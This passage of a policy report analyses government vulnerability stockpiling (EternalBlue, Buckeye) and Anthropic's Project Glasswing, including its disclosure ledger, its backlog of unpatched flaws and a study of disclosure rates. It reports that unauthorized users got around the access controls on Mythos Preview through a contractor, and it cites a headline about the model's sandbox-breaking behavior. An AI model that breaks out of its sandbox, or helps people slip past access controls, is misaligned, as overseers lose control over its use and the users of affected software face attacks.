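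Symantec could not establish how Buckeye got the tools. It thought the group might have captured network traffic during an NSA attack and built its own version from that. The evidence fits this fairly well. Buckeye's DoublePulsar differed from the leaked one and seemed to be newer, and the group never used the NSA's program for managing its tools, which suggests that Buckeye had only a few of them. Symantec considered a poorly secured NSA server or a rogue insider less likely. In a statement that Scoop published as *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, the company said it had never before seen a group recover unknown exploits used against it and use them to attack others.

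If Symantec's explanation is right, each use of a flaw risks giving it away. The rediscovery rates cited in the VEP debate do not measure this risk. Buckeye told nobody what it had, and the public did not find out for three years. The tools may also have spread further. Buckeye seemed to stop work in mid-2017, but someone kept using its exploit and its version of DoublePulsar until at least September 2018.

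A flaw produces intelligence only if its holder uses it, but the targets most worth spying on, such as a rival intelligence service, are also the most likely to notice the attack and copy it.

### Microsoft's charge and the officials' reply

Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*. He wrote that flaws held by governments had repeatedly leaked and caused widespread damage, and compared the theft of EternalBlue to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He called for a "Digital Geneva Convention", an international agreement that would require governments to report flaws to software makers instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. He accepted that Microsoft had the first responsibility for its products and that customers had to install updates.

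Ledgett (2017), in *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession*, answered that full disclosure would be unilateral disarmament, because neither allies nor adversaries would follow the American example. He wrote that American agencies used these tools every day to protect troops and disrupt terrorist plots, and that giving them up would lead to deaths. He also thought the missile comparison put all the blame on the government. In his version, the software industry built the warhead by selling flawed products, and customers built the rocket motor by failing to patch them.

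Emptywheel (2017) accused Ledgett of attacking a position his opponents did not hold, since they were questioning how the NSA reviews flaws, not demanding that it disclose every one. That is true of many of the NSA's critics, but Smith's proposal came close to full disclosure. Ledgett's phrase still doesn't quite fit that proposal, because an agreement that binds all governments would not be unilateral. However, nobody could easily check whether a government was still keeping flaws secret under such an agreement.

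Ledgett also argued that without these flaws the attackers would have used others. This is plausible for NotPetya, which came from a capable intelligence service and had another way to spread. It is much less convincing for WannaCry, which Ledgett called poorly executed. People who made basic mistakes with a finished exploit would probably have struggled to write one as good. His focus on Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, was also wrong for the NHS, where XP machines were a minority of the infected devices. His figure of over 90 percent of flaws disclosed offers little reassurance here, because EternalBlue was one of the flaws withheld.

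His claim about intelligence is harder to judge, because the former employees who praised EternalBlue's results spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot see what the NSA learned or whether it could have learned it another way. The harm from secrecy is clearer. As The Conversation pointed out, if the NSA had told Microsoft five years earlier, users would have had far longer to update. Some would still have ignored the patch, but organizations replace many of their computers over five years, and the new ones would have come without the flaw. The NSA could also have used EternalBlue for a year or two and then disclosed the flaw, which would have preserved some of the intelligence and still given users years to patch.

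### Theft harms people who had no say

A stockpile of flaws can harm outsiders without its holder ever misusing it. Even if the NSA used EternalBlue only against legitimate targets and with good reason, British patients still lost their appointments and Maersk's ships were still stuck outside ports. Rules on how an agency may use a flaw don't protect these people once someone else has it.

The holder of a flaw also suffers little of the harm if it leaks. WannaCry mostly spared American systems, and the US military had updated especially vulnerable software in the years since the NSA began using EternalBlue. An agency that weighs only its own country's interests will therefore keep more flaws than it would if it counted everyone's losses. Flaws in widely used software are especially tempting to keep because they give access to the most targets, but they also do the most harm if they leak.

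The risk of theft grows with time and with the number of holders. If a holder has, say, a 3 percent chance each year of having its store stolen, the chance over five years is 14 percent. If ten holders keep the same flaws and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses them in a single year is 26 percent. This favors having few holders, but a combined store is also a better target. An article in The Cipher Brief made this point about the VEP, where thieves might find many agencies' flaws in one place.

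The world was also fairly lucky with EternalBlue. The Shadow Brokers advertised their theft eight months before they published the exploit, which gave the NSA time to warn Microsoft. A thief who wanted to use the exploit quietly would not have advertised the theft.

### Stealing a list and stealing a model

The NSA lost a fixed set of tools. Once it knew what had been stolen, it could tell Microsoft exactly what to fix, and each machine that received the patch was permanently safe from EternalBlue. If thieves copied an AI model that finds flaws, its developer could not give software makers a similar list. The thieves could search programs the developer had never examined, and keep finding flaws after the first ones were patched. They could also use the model to turn newly published patches into exploits, which would endanger organizations that patch slowly, like the hospitals and companies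 that took more than two months to install Microsoft's patch.

In the first days, though, a stolen exploit may be worse than a stolen model. EternalBlue worked immediately and needed little skill, whereas thieves with a model would need powerful computers to run it and time to search for flaws. Meanwhile, defenders could run the same model on the same software and patch what it found. Microsoft couldn't do this before the NSA's warning because it didn't know where to look. But this defense depends on software makers keeping up with the findings and users installing the patches. In 2017, even a single patch released before the attacks did not reach enough machines.

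An AI model is also easier than an exploit to use without giving it away. If Buckeye did reconstruct its tools from captured traffic, it could do so because an exploit has to reach the target's machine, whereas a model does not. A target that captured an attack written by a model would learn about one flaw and could perhaps reuse that exploit, but it would be no closer to having the model. A government could therefore use such a model for years without giving away the ability to write exploits, though it would still lose individual exploits.

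Intruders can also use a model without copying it, as unauthorized users did with Mythos Preview. The developer can then cut off their access and, if it has kept good records, see which programs they searched and what flaws they found. It is then in roughly the NSA's position after the theft: it knows which flaws to report and needs them patched before attackers use them.

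## Project Glasswing and the unfixed flaws that AI companies hold

Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give the companies behind widely used software a head start on attackers. By November 2026, participants had found well over 100,000 flaws with the Mythos models. Anthropic publishes running counts only for open-source software, where it knew of patches for about one in eight of the flaws it had reported.

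### Who got the model

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven other launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Participants could use it to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs without the source, and run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for early use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $125 per million of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

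Most of these partners differ from the NSA because they make much of the software they search. If Microsoft finds a flaw in Windows, it can start on a patch itself. But a partner that finds a flaw in an open-source library learns about a weakness in other organizations' systems that use the library, as well as in its own.

Anthropic withheld the model because it expected similar abilities to soon reach people who would misuse them, and it wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as they could first. It also lacked a reliable way to block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to test new safeguards on a weaker model. Bruce Schneier's first reaction, in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (Schneier on Security, 2026), was that the launch was "very much a PR play". He still agreed with those who were alarmed, and thought such tools would spread before anyone was ready.

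On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, sectors the first group had barely covered. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company selected them based on the harm an attack could do, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* notes that the company did not identify the organizations or their countries. The Financial Times reported that they included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Demand for access far exceeded supply, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months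 of lobbying by organizations seeking it.

In August, Anthropic began to offer the results of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how a business customer can use Claude Security to scan its own code with Mythos 5. The customer receives a list of flaws with suggested patches, but can't ask the model to write an exploit. This gives knowledge of the flaws to people who can fix them, while the ability to find more stays with Anthropic. Open-source code is harder to handle this way because anyone can download it, and a list of its flaws would help an attacker as much as its maintainer.

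In October the company merged Glasswing with a scheme for vetted security professionals that had run alongside it, as it explained in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The combined program has three tiers, set out in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026):

- Defense Access covers the study of flaws and malware. Security teams, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within days.
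- Red Team Access adds penetration tests. Only organizations can apply, and a review may take weeks.
- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks. It is for a small number of organizations authorized to test systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank networks. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government, but existing Glasswing members moved in without new approval for the models they already used.

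Anthropic tested the tiers with another of its models, Claude Opus 5.5, on ten simulated attacks with five attempts at each. For a user outside the program, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) describes this as effectively the same success rate as with no safeguards. That tier still blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware. Otherwise, its safety depends on Anthropic having picked the right organizations and noticing if one misbehaves.

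By November, approved users could run Mythos 5.2 for $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That was about a third of the April price for Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that business customers outside the program could have the model scan their code through Claude Security. The US government had suspended Mythos 5 for a time under export controls, so access had not widened steadily.

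Schneier and Lie's objection that a private company was deciding alone whom to defend first is therefore weaker now, but it still partly applies. Their essay for Schneier on Security also asked for independent audits and funded access for academics. At the launch, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might be the best place for this work in the medium term. Under the October rules, Anthropic still decides who gets in, and the US government takes part in decisions at the top tier. A hospital in Brazil or a bank in Kenya, for example, has no representative in that review.

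### From a suspicion to a public record

At first, only Anthropic knows about a candidate flaw in open-source software. One of six outside security firms then reproduces the flaw, judges its severity and writes a report, so the firm's staff know about it before the software's maintainer does.

Anthropic's dashboard includes a public ledger of findings that the company has reported or plans to report. Until Anthropic tells the maintainer about a flaw, the entry consists of a date and a hash, a string computed from the flaw's full description using a standard formula. Nobody can recover the description from the hash. After the report goes out, the entry also gives the severity and the date of discovery, but it still doesn't name the program.

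The maintainer then normally has 90 days to fix the flaw. Anthropic may add 14 days if the maintainer is making progress. If attackers are already using a critical flaw, Anthropic aims for a patch or other protection within seven days, and may allow seven more. If the maintainer hasn't answered after 30 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, who then also learns of the flaw, and to publish when time runs out even if no patch exists. If many projects contain the same mistake, Anthropic is supposed to tell every affected maintainer before the public. It reserves the right to change any deadline in extenuating circumstances.

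Patrick Garrity, an analyst at the security vendor VulnCheck, found Anthropic's disclosure policy confusing. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), he noted that one part of the policy calls for publishing details after 90 days or when a patch is released, whichever comes first, while another calls for waiting 45 days after the patch. The two rules are compatible if the early details are a short warning and the full technical account comes later, but the policy doesn't make this explicit.

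A more serious gap is that the policy sets no deadline for reporting a flaw to the software's maker. Anthropic says only that it aims to notify makers "as soon as possible", so it could take four months to send a report without breaking a specific rule, while a maintainer who took four months to write a patch would miss a deadline. For anyone worried about a private store of flaws, the wait before the report matters more, because nobody who could write the patch knows that it is needed.

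These stages do not apply to flaws that partners find in their own products. Confidentiality agreements originally covered those findings. According to Tech Brew, an Anthropic spokeswoman said that partners had asked for the agreements and that the company later adapted them so that important information could spread. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that financial regulators had privately pressed for this because most of them were outside the program.

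The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July, while Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found about 5,500 between April and October, according to Help Net Security. The partners' total is rough because, as ETV Bharat explained, it comes from 33 reports by some of the partners, who sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic thinks the true total is higher. The public dashboard covers only open-source software, so it doesn't show how many of the 129,000 flaws the partners have fixed.

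Anthropic may also hold copies of what its customers find. By default, it keeps data from Mythos sessions for 30 days to monitor for misuse, and when a customer finds a flaw, the session data will usually include a description of it. Anyone who stole this data could get a month of findings from many companies. Customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic stores nothing can keep that agreement for now, which means Anthropic holds no copy of their findings but has a harder time detecting misuse. Anthropic plans a system that would monitor data stored on the customer's side, which would avoid most of this trade-off.

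### How large the backlog is

The best early figures come from an update Anthropic published on 22 May. Mythos Preview had found 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the two most serious grades. Reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, had checked 1,752 of those. They judged 1,587 (90.6 percent) to be real and agreed that 1,094 (62.4 percent) were high or critical.

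Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 of the 1,357 serious flaws, or 39 percent, to maintainers and had another 827 waiting. Maintainers had patched 75, which is 14 percent of those reported and under 6 percent of the total. Anthropic had sent out 175 of the 530 unchecked, so they count as serious only by the model's own rating. Even so, hundreds of serious flaws were known to Anthropic and its contractors but not to anyone who could fix them.

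The dashboard counts flaws of every severity. Its totals for 22 May, which Openwall (2026) preserves in a mailing-list archive, can be set beside those for 2 November:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside firm's check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
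| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, even though the share with a patch doubled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week, excluding duplicates it later removed, and learned of about 23 patches a week. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the 4,458 flaws they already had, even if Anthropic reported no more. The true figures are probably somewhat better, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic has to look for those patches itself and expects to miss some.

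At most 4,147 confirmed flaws were still waiting to be reported in November. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of those. The true number may be lower because Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed even if it turns out to be a duplicate or something the maintainer won't fix. Roughly 28,000 more candidates had not been checked by a firm or sent to a maintainer. The firms start with the findings that look most serious, so their 94 percent success rate may not hold for the rest.

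### Why maintainers asked for fewer reports

Maintainers were already receiving many poor AI-written bug reports when Anthropic's began to arrive. A bad report can look much like a good one, so someone has to read each report to tell which it is. Valid reports then need patches, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down so that they had more time to design them. Deadlines add to the pressure, because a volunteer who receives 20 reports on one day has three months to patch all 20 flaws before any that remain may become public.

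Mozilla, which has paid engineers, by contrast encouraged Anthropic's researchers to send everything in bulk without validating each finding, according to Anthropic. The researchers had found their first Firefox flaw with an earlier Claude model, and three of them had checked it before they filed a report. In that time, the model had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser.

Other maintainers have since asked for unchecked findings too. By November, 63 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported had gone out without an outside firm's check, although its policy says that a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed each one. Skipping the outside check gets reports to maintainers sooner but leaves them to weed out the false alarms, which is reasonable for a project that asked for unchecked reports and has the staff.

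Slower reporting also gives others time to find the same flaws first. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that had already been patched when Anthropic reported them. The ledger listed only 202 fixed flaws at that point, so this was not a fluke. These cases were harmless because someone had fixed the flaws, but an attacker who found a flaw first would not have patched it.

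### What outsiders can check

In April, outsiders had little information with which to judge the model. Anthropic had said that its security contractors agreed with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 cases, but Schneier and Lie pointed out in Schneier on Security that this figure did not measure how often the model raised false alarms. Other researchers had found that models which catch nearly every real flaw also report plausible but nonexistent flaws in code that has already been fixed. A skilled person would still have to sort the output of such a model, so it would be less useful to an amateur attacker than the announcement implied.

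The 90.6 percent figure in the May update partly addressed this, but it covered only findings that the model itself had rated as serious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security, Schneier still complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data seemed off to him, and that the company was still asking people to trust it. Anthropic said it withheld details because publishing them before users had installed patches would put those users at risk. That is a good reason to keep a particular flaw secret, but it doesn't apply to totals, and Anthropic has since published more of those.

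Garrity's review, nearly five months into the program, is the most thorough outside check so far. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger listed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Garrity also cited Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Of the five findings Stenberg received from Mythos, one was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

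One small sample from a carefully maintained program doesn't refute a success rate measured on thousands of findings. The severity gap is stronger evidence, and it suggests readers should discount any count of "serious" flaws that relies on the model's own rating. Garrity also doubted the success rate because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. That comparison is weaker evidence, since a duplicate can be a real flaw.

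When Anthropic publishes the description of a flaw, anyone can run the formula on it and confirm that the result matches the hash already in the ledger. The company therefore can't rewrite the description after posting the hash, or invent a discovery later and claim it predates the hash.

But the ledger can't reveal a flaw that Anthropic never entered. If the company kept one for itself, by choice or at a government's request, the ledger would look the same. Withdrawn entries leave a smaller gap. Anthropic withdraws an entry for reasons such as a mistaken finding or an earlier report by someone else, and if it does so before publication, outsiders see only the hash and a date. There were 245 withdrawn entries when Garrity looked. Most were presumably withdrawn for ordinary reasons, but outsiders can't confirm that. An auditor with access to the full list could, which is one practical argument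 for the independent audits that Schneier and Lie wanted.

### Unauthorized users on launch day

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got around the access restrictions on Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen. Fortune (2026) added that the group managed this partly because one member worked for a third-party contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group had the model before CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

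Anthropic could still shut the group out, but the list of approved organizations is evidently a poor guide to who can use the model. Each organization has employees and contractors, and if 200 organizations give access to 20 people each, 4,000 accounts can reach it. Anthropic required the organizations it added in June to meet its security requirements first, and the later program adds monitoring. Neither measure would necessarily stop a contractor from sharing a valid login with friends, but monitoring should make two weeks of regular use easier to notice.

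Offering the scans without the model, as Claude Security does, is probably the better protection. Someone who broke into a customer's account would still see the flaws found in that customer's scans, but couldn't direct the model to attack a target of their choice.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI also restricts its cyber models. Within days of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to the general public. On 14 April, it described its vetting program, Trusted Access for Cyber. In a headline from the end of that month, listed by AppSec Santa (2026), TechCrunch said OpenAI was limiting its own Cyber model after "dissing" Anthropic for limiting Mythos. By early June, OpenAI was testing a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with selected partners, according to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing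 Expansion*.

OpenAI's terms resemble those that Anthropic adopted later. Axios described a two-tier system in which OpenAI vets security researchers and organizations before they can use the models meant to speed up their defensive work. OpenAI appears to have kept this split in its next generation of models. When Anthropic compared its models with OpenAI's in November, it used GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, for most kinds of work and a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, for a test of simulated attacks.

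The two companies differ more in what the public can learn about the flaws. In June, Garrity called Anthropic the first organization to handle this many AI-found flaws in a way that anyone could examine. If that was right, OpenAI's approved users were searching for flaws with no comparable public count of how many they had found, reported or seen patched. Much of the criticism of Anthropic's backlog relies on figures Anthropic itself published. Critics would have a hard time finding out whether OpenAI's backlog is smaller or larger.

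## What happened to software makers inside and outside Glasswing

Companies that got Mythos Preview in April 2026 soon began publishing far more flaws in their own products, but so did many companies without access at the launch. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London tried to work out how much of the increase came from the model and whether the model also helped attackers. Mosk used 176,384 CVE records published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 entries that appear only in China's national database.

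### The comparison

Disclosures were growing anyway, so a simple before-and-after count would overstate the model's effect. Mosk instead used difference-in-differences. He measured how much disclosures changed over the same months at firms with and without access, and took the gap between the two changes as the effect of access. For example, if disclosures triple at firms with the model and grow by half at the others, the method attributes a doubling to access. This works only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the model.

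His group with access has 13 members: the 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. He compared them mainly with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control from all its models, so none of these firms could have joined. They also make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems. Other firms are harder to use as a comparison because some may be among the roughly 150 organizations that Anthropic added in June but did not name.

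Chinese firms have AI tools, but weaker ones. On ExploitBench, a test of how well a model develops exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. Mosk's results therefore show the effect of access to Mythos Preview for firms that would otherwise have used weaker AI, not the effect of AI in general.

As a check, he made a second comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel. This comparison ends in May 2026, before any of them could have gained access through the expansion.

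### How much disclosure rose

From October 2025 to September 2026, disclosures at the 13 firms rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms. That is about 36 more flaws a month for the average firm, which had previously published 29. The estimate is imprecise because it covers so few firms. When Mosk calculated the effect for each firm separately and averaged the results, the plausible range ran from about 40 to 240 percent. But no single firm accounts for the increase, and he found no effect when he repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier.

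The increase was very uneven. Google's monthly count rose from about 70 flaws before the launch to 671 from June to September, and Microsoft's rose from about 100 to 592. The Next Web (2026) reported that Microsoft's July update alone fixed a record 622 flaws. The Linux Foundation's monthly count barely changed, from 8.9 to 9.5. The raw average roughly quadrupled; the main estimate is smaller partly because it gives each firm equal weight.

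The increase included high-impact flaws, those that could do more damage than the median flaw, which rose by about 150 percent, or 23 more per firm each month. Memory errors, the easiest kind for AI to confirm because they make a program crash, nearly doubled. But flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, also nearly doubled.

The firms seem to have been finding new flaws rather than clearing out old reports. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change. A firm might reserve the number only once a patch is ready, so the shorter gap doesn't prove that it handled each flaw quickly. Better evidence of new discoveries is that finds credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32.

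### How much of it was the model

The increase was only about 40 percent when measured against the 26 non-Chinese firms, and the plausible range just includes zero. Much of the difference is probably due to timing, because that comparison covers only the first two months after the launch, when the effect measured against Chinese firms was also smaller. But the evidence for the large summer effect comes almost entirely from the comparison with Chinese firms.

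Oracle's increase is a reason for caution about the summer figures. Oracle was not among the 13, yet its monthly count of flaws rose from 28 before the launch to 719 from June to September, more than Google's or Microsoft's. It may have been one of the unnamed organizations that got access in June. If it was not, something other than Mythos Preview can produce an equally large surge.

Other AI models may also explain part of the effect. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public in February, and Chinese firms could not use that either. When Mosk allowed for a separate change starting in February, he found an increase of about 57 percent from that month, and the further effect he attributed to Mythos Preview fell to about 63 percent. The split is rough, because some partners already had Mythos Preview in March. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 in April and started its own program for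 trusted partners on 7 May, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). Mosk had no similar test for OpenAI's models, so they may have caused some of the effect.

Anthropic chose makers of very widely used software as partners rather than picking firms at random, and these partners' disclosures were already growing somewhat faster than those of Chinese firms. Allowing for that trend lowers the main estimate to about 100 percent. Partners also got free credits and a reason to put more staff on the work, so the estimate measures the effect of the whole program, not just the model.

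Chinese disclosure rules, which make firms report flaws to the government and limit what they may share abroad, are a limited problem for the comparison. They had been in force since 2021, and a constant difference between the groups does not affect the result. A new clampdown in April would affect it, but Mosk found no sign of one. Chinese makers issued CVE numbers for 62 flaws per month after the launch, up from 46 before it.

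A temporary slowdown at one source of Chinese data could have inflated the result. VulDB, an independent service that issues many of the CVE numbers for Chinese products, issued 172 of them in April and only 18 in July, then recovered in August. This lowered the count of Chinese disclosures in the same months that the gap widened. But total Chinese disclosures still rose over the half-year, so the slowdown can't explain most of the effect.

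*Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, counted about 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 notable organizations in June. Epoch AI (2026) later put July's figure at about 2,500, five times the highest month before the announcement. Across everyone who issues CVE records, the monthly total rose from 5,923 in March to 17,004 in October. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported a July forecast of roughly 66,000 CVEs for the year, 46 percent above the original forecast. By Epoch AI's count, the year's total passed the July forecast in September.

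These figures fit Mosk's account but do not confirm it independently, because both draw on the same public records and include several of the same companies. Epoch AI also has no comparison group and notes that greater interest in looking for bugs may explain part of the rise. Some of the growth began before the launch. Flaws reported across GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code, quadrupled in the first three months of 2026 compared with the previous 90 days, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026).

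### Where outside researchers went

Many large software makers run bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Outside researchers did not get Mythos Preview, so those who searched Google's or Microsoft's code now had to compete with the companies' own teams, which had a stronger tool. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams credited with at least one flaw in 2024, and compared them by how much of their work that year was on the 13 firms' products.

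After the launch, researchers who had worked only on those products reported 57 percent fewer flaws in them, relative to researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese makers and were as likely as before to report something in a given month, so they had changed where they looked rather than stopped looking. Companies that never had the model may therefore have received some of its benefit.

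Both figures are uncertain. Mosk's standard errors are consistent with a drop of anywhere from 7 to 80 percent. The 57 percent decline among the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on the 13 firms' code amounts to about one fewer flaw per person every two years. Some of that decline seems to have started in 2025, perhaps because researchers who found unusually many flaws in 2024 were returning to their usual rate.

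Overall, outside reports to the 13 firms roughly tripled, from 18 to 54 a month per firm, and most of the increase came from people who had no credited finds in 2024. Mosk doesn't establish why they started reporting, but AI tools that anyone can use are a plausible reason. Beazley Security's *AI drives 36% surge in disclosed vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, a reward program run by HackerOne, paused submissions, citing AI-assisted research.

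An outsider who finds a flaw can usually publish it if the software's maker does nothing, but an employee usually can't. If experienced outsiders move away from the most widely used software, its makers will more often be the only ones who know about its flaws. The newcomers could replace those outsiders, but only if they can find the harder flaws.

### Why attacks did not rise with disclosures

Mosk checked two catalogs of flaws known to have been exploited to see whether attackers had used the additional flaws. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the 13 firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. Most of the drop was in zero-days, which Mosk defines as flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication.

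But after the launch, the 13 firms together still published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, the same as before. The share fell because the firms published many more flaws overall.

Suppose a group of firms publishes 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4 percent. The firms then use AI to find and publish another 1,800 that no attacker knows about. If attackers still exploit 14, the share drops to 0.5 percent, although customers face as many exploited flaws as before. The share of zero-days also falls almost automatically, because the firms found the additional flaws by scanning and not because of an attack.

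The ranges in this table are 95 percent intervals calculated from Mosk's standard errors.

| Change at the 13 firms | Against Chinese firms | Against large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | +119% (+46 to +228) | +40% (−5 to +107) |
| Share exploited within one month | −0.9 points (−1.8 to −0.1) | −0.6 points (−1.7 to +0.4) |
| Share exploited within three months | −0.8 points (−1.8 to +0.3) | −1.2 points (−2.2 to −0.2) |
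| Share already exploited at disclosure | −0.8 points (−1.6 to −0.1) | −0.9 points (−1.6 to −0.1) |
| Number exploited within three months | Too few cases | −34% (−68 to +38) |

Mosk calls the decline in the share "suggestive rather than established", but in his abstract he concludes more boldly that AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them. The data show that attackers did not noticeably use the additional flaws in the first three months, but not that attackers would otherwise have found them. If they would have, the number of zero-days should eventually fall, but it had not yet fallen. Mosk points out that most of the zero-days used in 2026 were probably prepared before the launch, and that the 13 firms have only about four a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect this early.

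A standard scoring system rated the additional flaws about as likely to be exploited as earlier ones, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures. Across the industry, the number of newly disclosed flaws with public demonstration code rose 76 percent in a year, according to Rapid7 figures in Help Net Security's *8,539 reasons to rethink how vulnerabilities get patched* (2026). Attackers may have had more flaws and exploit code than they could use, and they may still catch up. Mosk's data are also too sparse to rule out even a doubling of attacks that began only after disclosure.

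Later figures for the whole industry are less comforting. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication held steady at about 200 in the first half of 2026. But Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). They think most of the growth came from flaws already public, perhaps because AI helps attackers study patches. Zero-days averaged 11 a month but reached 22 in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Mosk's count covers only exploited flaws published by the end of May, so it misses the summer.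 Google's numbers cover all software makers, so they do not show whether the 13 firms did better or worse than the rest.

### Flaws and patches that the study could not see

Mosk found no sign that the surge in discoveries slowed fixes. He could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent for flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, reported to software makers. The teams that package Linux for users also shipped most fixes as fast as before, with a median of one day.

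These measures leave out the flaws most likely to be stuck waiting for a fix, because a flaw enters the data only after somebody publishes it. Mosk's estimate amounts to roughly 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms, whereas Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Mosk concludes that the shortage may be in the capacity to fix flaws, and that his figures understate how many the model found.

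The backlog is smaller than that gap because some of the missing flaws have already been fixed. Google's researchers noted that cloud companies often fix flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE number. Outsiders can't tell how many flaws were fixed this way. CVE records also have no standard label for flaws found by AI. In the first half of the year, VulnCheck could connect only 126 published records to Anthropic's reported findings. Mosk's evidence that the model caused the increase comes from his comparison of firms, not from CVE records in which the model is listed as the finder.

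Mosk also could not see whether users installed the fixes. In a September survey, 66 percent of security leaders at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more admitted knowingly leaving serious flaws unpatched at least sometimes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched*. Chainguard, a security company with an interest in the result, commissioned the survey, but the result is consistent with the slow patching that Verizon found. More disclosures could leave those companies with more flaws that are publicly known but unpatched.

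### Who gained

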